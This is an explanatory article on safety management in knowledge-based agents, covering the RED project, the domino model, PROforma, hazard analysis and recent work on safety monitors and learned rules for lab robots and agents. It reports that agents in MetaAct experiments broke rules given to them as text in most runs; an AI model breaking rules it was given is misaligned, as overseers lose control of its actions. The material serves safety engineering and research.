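# Safety management in knowledge-based agents that advise people or act on their own

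## Knowledge-based agents and why sound reasoning is not enough for safety

A knowledge-based agent is a computer program that chooses actions by reasoning over explicitly stored facts, rules and plans. An agent that helps treat asthma might store the fact that a patient's peak flow (how fast they can breathe out) is low, a rule that grades an attack as severe when peak flow falls below some level, and a plan for treating severe attacks. Because each of these is a separate statement, a doctor can read it, dispute it and ask for a change without anyone rewriting the rest of the program.

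Safety management in knowledge-based agents means designing them with written rules and checks for avoiding harm, separate from the knowledge they use to do their jobs. Researchers developed this idea in the 1990s, largely for cancer treatment and for planning programs, and developers have returned to it for robots and for agents built on large language models.

A knowledge-based agent can advise people or act on its own. In decision support, the agent recommends an action, or criticises one that somebody has proposed, and a person decides. An autonomous agent carries out its decisions without a person approving each one. *A canonical theory of dynamic decision-making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) defines an autonomous agent as an entity, usually software, that inhabits an environment, reacts to events there and behaves purposefully to achieve its goals. The environment may be physical,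 as for a vehicle, or virtual, as for a program that works on the web.

### Sound conclusions that cause harm

An agent's reasoning is sound when its conclusions follow correctly from its stored facts and rules. Those facts and rules may still be false or leave out something that matters.

The other terms come from safety engineering. Harm is injury to people or damage to things they value. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, such as a penicillin prescription for someone with an allergy to it. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a rare but fatal reaction can be a bigger risk than a common rash. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies these terms to present-day AI, where new uses create new hazards that lead to new forms of harm.

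In an invented case, an agent in a general practice has a record that a 72-year-old man has arthritis in one knee and that paracetamol has not relieved the pain. It also has a rule that if paracetamol fails to relieve arthritis pain, the doctor should prescribe ibuprofen tablets. The agent therefore recommends ibuprofen tablets. This conclusion follows from the record and the rule, and it would be reasonable advice for many patients. But the man also takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. A hospital clinic prescribed it, and nobody entered it in the practice's records. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious stomach bleeding.

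Adding the missing fact might not help. If the people who wrote the knowledge base thought only about pain relief, it will have no rule about bleeding, and the agent will make the same recommendation even with warfarin on the record. The patient may also be unusual in some other way, such as having failing kidneys, and may be harmed by a dose that suits nearly everyone else. Or a rule that made sense on a hospital ward, where nurses would notice early signs of bleeding, may now be applied to people who live alone. The agent makes no logical error in any of these cases, so a proof that it reasons soundly would not reveal the problem.

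*Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes intrinsic safety, which concerns the integrity of the knowledge base and the programs that use it, from consequential safety, which concerns what happens when somebody acts on the output. "Expert system" was the usual term at the time for a program that applies stored expert knowledge. Such a program can give unsafe advice even when its knowledge base has no demonstrable errors and its software runs exactly as designed. Fox and colleagues thought this unavoidable in any field that people do not fully understand, because the knowledge there is always incomplete and often uncertain, and the people who supplied it may not know where it stops applying.

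Even intrinsic safety is hard to achieve. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, Rushby (1988) pointed out that the rule interpreters of the time were often not sound. Prolog, a widely used logic programming language, finds proofs by matching patterns that contain variables. A correct matcher must refuse to match a variable with an expression that contains that variable, but Prolog systems left out this test, the "occurs check", to save time. Rushby also noted that when several rules apply at once, the choice among them can depend on trivial details, so very similar inputs can lead to very different outputs. Better engineering can fix faults like these, but it would not fix the problem in the ibuprofen case.

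A good decision can also be carried out badly. Bury, Fox and Sutton, in *The PROforma guideline specification language*, note that even when clinicians make every decision correctly, somebody may forget a task, do it too late or miss an adverse event. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006), in *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, counted about 65 decision points in breast cancer care where an error could significantly affect the treatment or the patient's safety. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing the course of care without one is 0.99 to the power 65, or about 52%. At an error rate of 5%, it is under 4%. Real errors are probably not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a low error rate on single recommendations can still leave a high chance of error over a whole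 course of treatment.

### The RED project and its claim about both roles

Much of this thinking came from John Fox's group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. In his editorial *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) described a growing worry about catastrophic errors by decision support systems and, worse, catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He thought AI researchers had focused too much on inference. Besides sound inference, a decision procedure has to take account of the possible harms of each action, how much information it needs to choose safely, and what should happen when new information casts doubt on an earlier choice. He wanted people to be able to trace the reasons for an error and, where practical, a skilled supervisor to have overriding control. Fox returned to the subject in a 1993 paper, *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*.

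By then Fox had a project to work on it, a three-year British effort called RED ("Rigorously Engineered Decisions") with a budget of £1.3 million. Tech Monitor reported on it while it was running. The cancer researchers were to build an application for managing patients, and Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, was to build one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. Queen Mary and Westfield College studied how to represent general safety concepts such as "fail-safe" in a program. A firm of solicitors looked into who would be liable if the advice turned out badly. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a later interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Fox described RED's aim more broadly as producing a general architecture for autonomous agents that people could trust to make decisions and carry out plans at least as competently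 as a human in a comparable job.

Das, Fox, Elsdon and Hammond published the architecture in 1997 and claimed that safe operation is a central issue whether the agent supports a person's decisions or acts by itself. When the agent acts by itself, nobody is there to stop a bad conclusion from taking effect. The RED argument about incomplete knowledge still applies to an agent that only advises, because a person may follow its advice. In the MIRI interview, Fox adds that an advisory system can prescribe inappropriate practices and deskill the professionals who carry the final responsibility.

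Robertson (1997) distinguished the two roles more sharply. In *Guest Editorial*, which introduced a journal issue on knowledge-based systems and safety, he wrote that occasional inaccuracies may be acceptable in a system that supports an operator rather than replacing one, and that this depends on the context of use. That is a fair point, but it assumes the operator can notice the inaccuracy. A doctor who knows about the warfarin will reject the ibuprofen, but one who has only the practice's own records is missing the same information as the agent, so having a human make the decision does not protect the patient.

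The book *Safe and sound* (Fox and Das, 2000) collects the group's work up to the end of the decade. *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001), a summary posted to a mailing list, describes the book's three parts: the group's method for building medical agents, a discussion of safety and hazard management, and the underlying formal logic. Fox and Das chose logic programming because they were building for real patients and wanted a foundation strong enough to give some guarantee of quality. Such a guarantee depends on the interpreter as well as the logic, as the missing occurs check in Prolog, a logic programming language, shows. The safety part of the programme spread less widely than the rest. Fox told MIRI that he had naively expected AI developers to accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, and that in commercial tools safety "always takes a back seat".

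### The domino model, one decision at a time

The core of the 1997 architecture is a diagram called the domino model. It has six kinds of stored information, which Fox labels in *The CREDO stack* as beliefs about the situation, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions. Each arrow between them stands for a reasoning process that produces one kind of information from others. In the 1997 paper and the book, every arrow has its own logic. The 2013 paper by Fox and colleagues restates the arrows as "signatures", which give the inputs and output of each step and leave the method open. For instance, "Belief × Ontology → Goal" means that goals depend on beliefs together with an ontology, their word for general background knowledge. They warn against reading "belief" and "goal" in the everyday sense, because here the terms are technical names for types of data.

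The man with the bad knee can illustrate the whole cycle. The agent starts with the beliefs that he is 72, that he has arthritis, and that paracetamol has not worked. Because the agent also knows that persistent pain needs treatment, these beliefs raise the goal of choosing a treatment. A developer can attach a safety rule at this first step, so that a belief that indicates danger raises its own goal. If the man's record mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding in the stomach, the agent should deal with that before the knee.

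Next the agent proposes candidates (Goal × Belief × Ontology → Candidate). Suppose they are ibuprofen tablets, ibuprofen gel and an exercise programme. A constraint such as "no ibuprofen tablets for anyone on warfarin" can remove an option at this step. This is simple and hard to bypass. But if an adviser removes the tablets without explanation, a doctor who had them in mind never learns why they were excluded, and may prescribe them anyway.

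The agent then collects arguments for and against each candidate. In Fox's account, an argument consists of a claim, the grounds for it, and a qualifier that states how much confidence the argument gives the claim. The qualifier can be a number, or it can just record whether the argument supports or opposes the claim, which is useful in medicine because exact probabilities are often missing. Here one argument would have the claim "prescribe ibuprofen tablets", the grounds "ibuprofen reduces inflammation in the joint", and the qualifier "supports".

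To turn arguments into a preference the agent has to aggregate them. The 2013 paper allows many methods, from expected utility to purely logical rules. The simplest one it mentions is the "Bentham rule", which subtracts the number of arguments against from the number for. With some invented arguments for the knee, the result looks like this:

| Candidate | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen tablets | strong relief; cheap; easy to take | can irritate the stomach | +2 |
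| Ibuprofen gel | works at the joint; little of it reaches the blood | weaker relief | +1 |
| Exercise programme | lasting benefit; no drug | slow to work; painful at first | 0 |

The tablets have the highest score. Counting the warfarin as one more argument against them lowers their score to +1, level with the gel. This gives the danger of a fatal bleed exactly as much weight as the low price. Giving arguments different weights would help, but somebody has to choose the weights, and enough small conveniences could still outweigh the danger of a bleed. This is the best reason to treat some safety rules as constraints that hold whatever the score.

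After weighing the options, the agent commits to one. In the 2013 paper, Fox and colleagues propose that it should commit if no further information would change the preferred option, or if getting that information would be worse than making a wrong decision. Asking the man what else he takes would take a few seconds, and a stomach bleed could kill him, so by this rule the agent should ask before it commits. But the rule only works if the knowledge base already links warfarin to the choice of painkiller. Without that link, his answer could not change the agent's preference, so the agent has no reason to ask.

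Commitment is also the natural point at which to require authorisation, meaning approval by a person or a rule before the agent may go ahead. The 2013 paper illustrates such a check with a simulation that is not meant to be realistic medicine. An agent with knowledge of cardiology receives the record of an elderly woman with chest pain and infers a possible heart attack. It sets itself the sub-goals of preventing clots and relieving pain, and finds two drugs that might do both, clopidogrel and aspirin. It prefers aspirin because aspirin is also inexpensive. Because a heart attack is dangerous, the agent marks its decision as provisional and does not act on it yet. The provisional status triggers a rule that sets a new goal of consulting a separate agent with specialist knowledge of drug safety. This arrangement keeps the drug-safety knowledge in one place. However, the trigger depends on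 how serious the illness is, so a sore knee would not prompt the check even though its treatment could be dangerous.

Suppose the agent does ask about other medicines, learns about the warfarin and commits to the gel. It adopts a plan to prescribe the gel, arrange a blood-clotting test within a week, and review the pain after two weeks. The clotting test is an obligation, which the agent or its user must fulfil by a deadline. Obligations belong in scheduling, as do constraints on the order of steps, such as a rule that nobody issues a repeat prescription before the test result is in.

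In the 2013 paper, an action is a step of a plan that does not break down further. If its preconditions hold, the agent may carry it out "without further decision-making". A precondition can be logical (the situation is as expected) or material (the clinic has the drug in stock). For an autonomous agent, the preconditions are the last check before it acts, so a danger that none of them covers will not stop it. The developer of the knee agent might therefore require, as preconditions, a doctor's signature and a list of medicines confirmed that day.

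Finally, the agent monitors the results, which become new beliefs. If the clotting test is abnormal, the precondition for a repeat prescription no longer holds, and the agent should postpone or drop that step and reconsider its earlier choice. A test that never took place is harder to handle, because it produces no observation and so no new belief. The developer therefore needs a rule that fires when the deadline for the result passes. Fox and colleagues add a further function, learning, in which the agent updates its general knowledge from experience. Learning can improve safety but can also reduce it, since the rules in use may then differ from the rules that somebody checked.

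### What R2L and PROforma make explicit

Because a diagram cannot run on a computer, the group developed a language called R2L in the RED project. Designers use it to write decisions and plans as separate structures. For each decision, they specify the situation that calls for it, the options, the relevant arguments and when the agent may commit. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* traces the group's later language, PROforma, back to the decision procedure of the 1997 paper. The group's own cancer treatment system was OaSiS. An EU project listed in CORDIS, the EU's research database, also dealt with cancer treatment and set out to combine the domino model with "safety axioms" for hazards that designers cannot foresee.

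Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996) set out four basic classes of task in *PROforma*. A plan is a set of subtasks that serve a clinical objective. A decision is a choice among options. An action is something that happens outside the computer, such as an injection, and an enquiry obtains a missing piece of information. Each class has a template for the designer to fill in. The template for a decision has fields for the candidates, the arguments, the commitment rules, the sources of information and the "mandatory information", without which nobody may commit. That last field directly addresses the missing warfarin. If the designer lists current medicines as mandatory, the agent cannot settle on ibuprofen until somebody has supplied that information.

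Protocols, a kind of plan, also have preconditions that define who is eligible and abort conditions that define when to abandon the treatment. The 1996 paper shows a PROforma application for acute asthma in the emergency department. Besides the ordinary steps, the application has an early, small version of a monitor, made up of two special decisions called "watchdogs" that check the patient's record for adverse events and possible hazards.

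Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, explain when a PROforma task may start. A scheduling constraint makes one task wait until another has finished. The PROforma engine, which runs the guideline, then checks the waiting task's preconditions and activates it only if they hold. So in their system for patients with high blood pressure, completing the decision about urgent referral does not by itself cause a referral. The system advised pharmacists, and when it inferred that a patient needed different medication, it passed the case to a doctor with authority to prescribe. The choice of a second drug was left entirely to the doctor. Sutton and colleagues could have encoded that choice, but thought that leaving it out would win more confidence. PROforma allows either a person or the system to choose among the candidates,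 so a system that advises could be made to act on its own with little change.

Tasks also give rules a context. Bury and colleagues note that in older rule-based systems, a rule often worked only because its author had written it for one situation, so moving it to another application was difficult and potentially hazardous. The same condition, such as "the patient takes warfarin", can be a clue in a diagnosis, a precondition for an operation or a reason against a drug. A task-based language places the condition inside the task where it has that role. Sutton and Fox (2003) went further in *The Syntax and Semantics of the PROforma Guideline Modeling Language* and published an operational semantics, which specifies precisely how an engine should run the language.

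There is evidence that this helps people follow guidelines. Fox and colleagues report a trial in which 24 clinicians assessed paper cases of suspected breast cancer with and without a PROforma tool. They made 16 potentially critical errors without the tool and one with it. The trial compared their decisions with the guideline's recommendations, so it shows that the tool helps clinicians follow the guideline, but not that the guideline is safe for patients its writers did not consider. The templates have the same limit. They include fields for preconditions and mandatory information, but a designer who has never considered warfarin will leave it out of both.

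### How well, and how badly

Rushby had already examined a related difficulty in 1988, how to specify what such a system must achieve. He wrote that there are generally no requirements for AI software. Users of a diagnostic program often cannot recognize a failure when they see one, and may find out much later, at an autopsy or when a mechanic strips down the engine.

He proposed splitting the requirements into service requirements and competency requirements. Service requirements cover everything that does not depend on expertise, such as input and output formats, speed, and the explanations the system must be able to produce. Developers can state and test these as strictly as for any other software. Competency requirements concern knowledge and skill, and may have to stay vague, as in "diagnose faults in this machine as well as the factory's experts do". For competency, he separated the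 desired level, how well the system should perform, from the minimum level, how badly it may perform. He expected minimum requirements to have much in common with safety specifications, and thought that showing a system meets the minimum requirements might decide whether people accept AI in critical work at all.

His example is AALPS, a program from the research institute SRI that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best loading plan, let alone check that a given plan was the best. But some of the loads were to be dropped by parachute, and the aircraft had to stay stable as heavy equipment moved through the hold and out. At a minimum, then, the trim (the balance of the aircraft in flight) must stay within defined limits at every stage of unloading. A second program with no skill in loading aircraft can test this by calculating the centre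 of gravity at each stage of the finished plan.

Comparison with human experts, the usual test of desired competency, is much less reassuring. In an evaluation of MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, a panel of experts judged its recommendations correct in 65% of cases. None of the nine humans in the same test, who ranged from students to faculty, scored above 62.5%. MYCIN did well by the desired standard, but the score does not show whether its recommendations in the other 35% of cases were slightly worse than ideal or dangerous.

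Rushby was cautious about how widely this would apply. He thought precise minimum requirements were most likely for programs that optimise something, where checking that an answer is acceptable is far easier than finding the best one. Such requirements are harder to write for medicine, but some are possible. "Never recommend ibuprofen tablets to a patient on warfarin" is as precise as a limit on trim, and a simple program could test every recommendation against it, provided the warfarin is on the record and somebody has thought to write the rule.

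## Finding hazards and writing safety rules

A program can check every prescription for the combination of ibuprofen and warfarin, but only after someone has noticed that the two drugs are dangerous together and written a rule about them. Safety engineers call the search for such dangers hazard analysis. They do it before a system goes into use, and developers use the results to decide which safety rules to write and how much evidence of safety to demand.

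### Searching with guide words

The best-known method for finding hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. It began at the chemical company ICI in 1963, when three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a phenol plant. Today, a team divides a process into small parts and states the "design intent" of each part, meaning what should happen there. The team then combines the part's parameters, such as flow or temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". *Dynamic risk assessment of hospital oxygen supply system by HAZOP* gives the formula "guide word + parameter = deviation", so "over" and "temperature" give "overtemperature". For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes and consequences, notes the existing safeguards and decides whether to add more.

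A guide word is meant to "stimulate imaginative thinking", according to the international standard quoted in a *Training Guide* (2014) for drug manufacturers. The current edition of that standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has extra guide words for clock time and order, and its worked examples include procedures as well as equipment.

Giving drugs by injection is a suitable process to try this on, because up to 48% of injected doses may involve an error of some kind, according to *Use of Pediatric Injectable Medicines Guidelines and Associated Medication Administration Errors*. Take one step in treating a cancer patient: after the taxol drip has finished, the nurse gives the prescribed dose of cisplatin into a vein over the prescribed time. Taxol and cisplatin are both chemotherapy drugs. Part of the team's worksheet might look like this:

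| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The patient gets no cisplatin | Two nurses each think the other gave it | Too little treatment for the tumour | One shared record of doses |
| More | The dose is too large | The doctor used an old body weight | Damage to kidneys and bone marrow | Weigh the patient that day |
| Late | The dose comes a week late | The clinic closed for a holiday | The tumour has time to regrow | Alert staff to overdue doses |
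| As well as | The patient also gets gentamicin, an antibiotic | Another doctor is treating an infection | Worse kidney damage | Choose a different antibiotic |
| Other than | The drug goes into the spinal fluid | The nurse picks up the wrong syringe | Possibly death | Connectors that fit only one kind of line |
| Wrong order | Cisplatin goes in before taxol | The pharmacy labels the bags wrongly | A severe shortage of infection-fighting white cells | Hold the cisplatin until the record shows that the taxol has finished |

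The causes and safeguards here are invented, but the dangers of gentamicin and of the wrong order are real. The danger of the wrong route is also real. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, by Hammond, Harris and colleagues, mentions fatal accidents in which patients received a wrong dose of methotrexate or another drug into the spinal fluid.

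The guide word "as well as" would also have helped the man with the bad knee. A team that asks "what if he takes something as well as the ibuprofen?" has a fair chance of thinking of warfarin, though somebody on the team still has to know that the combination is dangerous. The method also looks for deviations from the design intent, so if the protocol itself prescribes too much cisplatin, it won't flag a nurse who gives exactly that amount.

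A further weakness appears when a mistake in one step causes harm in another. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a study of a self-driving bus, notes that a traditional HAZOP leaves unclear how a risk in one module affects later modules and whether they can reduce it. Similarly, if a hospital ward records the wrong weight for a patient, the pharmacy can calculate correctly and still send too large a dose. Weber, Schulze and Jaehde (2022), in *Using failure mode and effects analysis to increase patient safety*, found that incorrect patient information was among the common failures in intravenous chemotherapy.

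System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method for examining these connections directly. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, then considers four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the decision support of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. It describes each unsafe command by its source, type, action and context. The knee case would become "the agent (source) provides (type) a recommendation of ibuprofen tablets (action) when the patient takes warfarin (context)". Changing "provides" to "must not provide" gives a first draft of a safety rule.

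### Four generic rules from cancer treatment

A worksheet like the one above yields one rule per danger. Before building OaSiS, the cancer treatment system from the RED project, Hammond, Harris, Das and Wyatt looked for patterns that many such rules share. They read many clinical trial protocols, which are detailed treatment plans of 30 to 50 pages each. A single clinic might use as many as 40 of them, or up to 2,000 pages. The team also talked with clinical and pharmacy staff. A fuller account, *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), credits specialists in medical computing as well.

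Chemotherapy provides plenty of hazards. It suppresses the bone marrow, which can leave a patient open to life-threatening infection or bleeding, and the gap between an effective dose and a dangerous one is usually narrow. Hammond and colleagues set out four generic rules in detail:

| Generic rule | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add an action that counteracts a hazardous effect | A necessary action has a potentially hazardous effect; the added action helps avoid it and is compatible with the plan | Give fluids beforehand, because chemotherapy causes vomiting and so dehydration |
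| Warn where incorrect execution is hazardous | A necessary action has a potentially hazardous effect if somebody does it incorrectly | Infuse the drug piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of major seizures |
| Avoid an action that aggravates a hazard | A necessary action has a potentially hazardous effect; another action makes that effect worse or more likely, and has an alternative that does not | Do not give gentamicin with cisplatin |
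| Avoid an action that reduces the efficacy of a necessary one | Another action makes a necessary action work less well, and is itself unnecessary or has an alternative | Do not give aspirin with interferon-α2a; indomethacin does not have this effect |

The rule on efficacy counts as a safety rule because weaker treatment lets a dangerous disease progress.

The gentamicin example shows how a program applies such a rule. Suppose a patient on cisplatin develops an infection, as patients with suppressed bone marrow often do, and a doctor adds gentamicin to the plan. The program has to establish five things:

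1. Cisplatin is a necessary part of the plan. The trial protocol provides this.
2. Cisplatin produces a certain effect, kidney damage.
3. Kidney damage is potentially hazardous.
4. Gentamicin makes kidney damage worse or more likely, because it is also toxic to the kidneys.
5. Gentamicin has an alternative without this effect, such as another antibiotic that works against the infection and spares the kidneys.

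If all five hold, the program concludes that the patient should not get gentamicin during cisplatin treatment. In OaSiS, the program runs this check after making its recommendation. The doctor may change the recommended treatment, and the program tests the change against the two "avoid" rules before accepting it. If the change fails this test, a safer alternative should take its place.

Because of the fifth condition, the rule does not apply when gentamicin is the only antibiotic that will work, so the program allows the treatment without a warning. Allowing it may be right, because an untreated infection could kill the patient sooner than damaged kidneys would. But the doctor would probably still want to know about the kidneys, so a developer might add a warning for cases without an alternative.

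Hammond and colleagues' example also goes further than their generic rule. It advises against gentamicin during cisplatin treatment "and immediately after" it, while the rule covers only "during". They acknowledged that their first version, written in a form of logic programming, could not represent the order of events, and they were experimenting with a richer logic that could also express obligation and authorisation.

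The rules about counteracting effects and giving warnings were also intended for programs that help researchers write new protocols. Given a database of drugs and their effects, such a program could generate sentences like "give fluids beforehand" for the printed protocol. Hammond and colleagues worried that highly trained clinicians might find these sentences patronising. People who get many obvious warnings may also stop reading them.

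### What transfers to another field

The four rules refer only to plans, actions and effects, not to drugs, patients or diseases, so Hammond and colleagues suggested that developers could reuse them in other domains.

The rule that forbade gentamicin also applies, without rewording, to a laboratory robot that has to disinfect a bench with bleach. Bleach can give off small amounts of chlorine, which is poisonous. If the robot is asked to rinse the bench with hydrochloric acid while the bleach is still wet, the rule forbids it, because disinfecting is necessary but has a potentially hazardous effect, the acid would make that effect far worse, and plain water would do for the rinse.

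However, all the facts had to be new. For each field, somebody must record which actions are necessary, what effects they have, which effects are hazardous, what makes those effects worse and what the alternatives are. General principles help little with this. Hammond and colleagues quote two instructions from cancer care: staff must shake a suspension of medroxyprogesterone acetate well before giving it, and must not shake GM-CSF. The same warning rule covers both drugs, but only a pharmacist or a handbook can supply the fact of which one to shake.

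The claim about transfer was also just a suggestion, since the review covered only cancer treatment. Even there, some safety knowledge did not fit. Certain protocols tell doctors not to reduce a dose for a particular reason. For example, high bilirubin in the blood should not be used as a reason to lower the dose of etoposide. Such a rule excludes one reason for lowering the dose but does not forbid lowering it for other reasons, and Hammond and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how best to handle this kind of rule.

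### Rules from documents

Entering facts and rules by hand is slow, and laboratories already have many written safety rules. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to turn these rules into checks that a laboratory robot's software can run. They started with 203 rules: 71 from safety manuals, 62 from standard hazard statements for chemicals, 50 that experts wrote for robots and 20 from chemical safety references. Rewording these gave 812 examples, and five annotators reviewed each one. The team then trained a language model to translate a written rule into a form with six fields.

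For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the fields would be:

- type: chemical incompatibility
- substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach)
- actions covered: pouring, transferring and mixing
- condition: the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- severity: high
- intervention: block the action

An ordinary program, the compiler, turns the completed form into a monitor that intervenes when the robot is about to break a rule. The monitor compares each proposed action with the current state of the laboratory, including what is in each container, and allows, modifies or blocks the action. The language model is not involved at this stage, so its mistakes can enter only through the translation.

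Yang and colleagues tested the monitors on 100 scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. With the trained model's translations, the monitors caught 41 of the 70 unsafe scenarios. With perfect translations, which the team supplied by hand, they caught 54. A better language model could therefore fix only the 13 misses, out of 29, that came from translation errors. The other 16 involved dangers that the form could not express, and catching them would take kinds of monitor that LabGuard does not have, such as one that tracks reactions that give off heat.

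Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% of simulated runs with the language model before its special training to 23.8% with the finished translator. Both conditions had monitors, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of having them. The rules came from a kind of source that was not in the training data. The finished translator was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule covers, scoring 79 out of 100, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time. Some of the mismatches were harmless, such as "80 < temp" in place of "temp > 80". All the experiments were simulated, so the software had exact data on what each beaker contained, which a real robot would have to infer from its sensors.

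### Rules from experience

A program can learn safety rules from records of what an agent did instead of from documents. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that experts have written and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Such labels could come from everyday use, for example when a user approves or rejects an action the agent proposes.

The rules combine yes-or-no properties that AutoSpec can compute for each action, such as "deletes files" or "is near a danger zone". Suppose the current rule blocks every network connection. AutoSpec runs the rule on the labelled records and collects its mistakes. The false alarms include nine harmless scripts that were using a package manager, a tool that downloads software. AutoSpec then uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for the simplest logical formula separating one group of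 examples from another. The property "is a package manager" picks out the false alarms, so AutoSpec adds it to the rule as an exception. In the next round, AutoSpec finds a script that stole a password in a way the rule did not cover, and adds a second rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside computer. It keeps a change only if the change improves the rules' score on the labelled records.

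Ma and colleagues tested this on 191 runs of agents that write and execute code and on 100 runs of simulated household robots. They measured the results with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of alarms that are justified and recall R is the share of unsafe runs that the rules catch. A perfect score is 1. The experts' rules for code caught nearly every unsafe run but raised 31 false alarms, for a score of 0.698. Their rules for household robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs, for a score of 0.493. After revision, the scores rose to 0.980 for code and 0.933 for household robots.

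The robot figures include all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, so at least some of those runs were not new to the program. Ma and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and they scored its rules on the other 30%. The rules scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, still a large improvement on the experts' rules. The revised rules also stay readable. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify and improve them at 4.83 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for a language model that labelled runs directly.

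AutoSpec needs a person to label each run. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's failures instead. One of its test environments is ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In some tasks the agent must select the thermometer before the object whose temperature it will measure, and the wrong order can end the task at once. A language model reads records of failed and successful runs and proposes a constraint by filling in one of six templates. The template for this case, "do A once before B", has the same form as the rule about taxol and cisplatin.

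MetaAct then tests the proposed constraint by going through the old records and noting which actions the constraint would have blocked. To pass, a constraint must block something in at least 30% of the failed runs. It may block at most 10% of the actions in successful runs, and at most 15% of the useful actions in a wider set that also includes failed runs with good scores. If the constraint fails, the language model gets a list of the specific mistakes and tries again, for up to three rounds. The model needs successful runs as well as failed ones. In an early experiment on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the model was given only failed runs, and its constraint wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful runs.

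With the finished constraints, the share of runs that broke a target rule fell from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop. When Zhao and colleagues put the same rules into the agent's instructions as text, the rates barely changed, at 70% and 39%. This is good evidence that an agent can break a rule it has been given. The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same constraint both blocked and counted the violations. In a separate experiment on ScienceWorld that averaged three repeats, the full system's violation rate was 17%. The gains in task scores, 10.1 and 8.0 points, are more independent evidence that the constraints were useful. But most of the failures were wasted steps and spoiled experiments, not injuries, and MetaAct found usable constraints for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types.

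### What each source misses

The gentamicin rule is a good example for comparing experts, documents and experience. A kidney specialist could write it before any patient was harmed, which is the main advantage of experts. But experts can overlook dangers, and they often make rules too broad or too narrow. In the AutoSpec tests, the expert rules for code raised too many false alarms, while those for robots missed too many dangers.

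A program like LabGuard could take the rule from a handbook, along with thousands of others that no single expert remembers. But handbooks leave out what trained readers already know. "Avoid drugs that are toxic to the kidneys" is clear to a pharmacist, but a program also needs a list of those drugs. Documents also go out of date. Thomas and colleagues found that some ready-made rules at Veterans Affairs were several versions behind the supplier's latest release.

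Experience can reveal dangers that nobody wrote down, and it shows where existing rules get in the way. Learning from experience would probably work badly for gentamicin, because the kidney damage it can cause may take days to show up in blood tests. A reviewer who judged the treatment on the day might label it safe, and a program that learned from this label could weaken a correct rule. Rare accidents may also be missing from the data. If an accident happens once in 10,000 runs, a collection of 291 runs, the size of AutoSpec's, has only about a 3% chance of including one. A program that learns from failures also needs a failure to happen first, which is acceptable on a simulated shopping site but not for injections into the spinal fluid.

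These sources have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. AutoSpec, for example, starts with expert rules and corrects them from experience. If a danger could kill someone the first time it occurs, the rule has to come from experts, documents or simulated accidents.

### Can anyone list the hazards in advance?

The main objection to this approach, and a serious one, is that nobody can list every hazard beforehand. Fox's group accepted that premise when they wrote that knowledge in fields like medicine is always incomplete. Hazard analysis does not remove the problem. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guidance *effective revalidation of risk assessments delta hazop*, repeated HAZOPs of the same plant tend to find fewer significant issues after two or three cycles. That may be because few hazards remain, or because similar people asking the same questions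 have run out of ideas, and the number of new findings does not show which.

Generic rules partly solve this problem because they can cover combinations that nobody has considered. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 drugs, more than any committee will discuss. But if someone records each drug's effects separately, a program can work out that two drugs both harm the kidneys and apply the rule about aggravating a hazard. The work of recording effects grows with the number of drugs rather than the number of pairs.

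Generic rules cover new combinations of known effects, but not effects that nobody knows about. For example, researchers learned that giving cisplatin before taxol is more dangerous than giving taxol before cisplatin by comparing the two sequences in a clinical trial. Nobody could have predicted this by applying generic rules to a list of each drug's separate effects.

Another reply is that the list need not be complete at the start if the system can learn to extend it. The 2026 experiments give this some support, but only within limits the developers set. AutoSpec had between 16 and 24 properties to work with in each field, and it cannot learn a rule about spilled water if none of them concerns water. Ma and colleagues argue that the mistakes remaining after learning show where a new property is needed, but this helps only with mistakes that somebody has noticed and labelled. Adding vocabulary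 is not always enough either. When Zhao and colleagues gave MetaAct a sixth template, designed for a common kind of failure, it found constraints for about the same number of task types as before. Most rejected constraints had failed because they blocked nothing in the failed runs they were meant to prevent.

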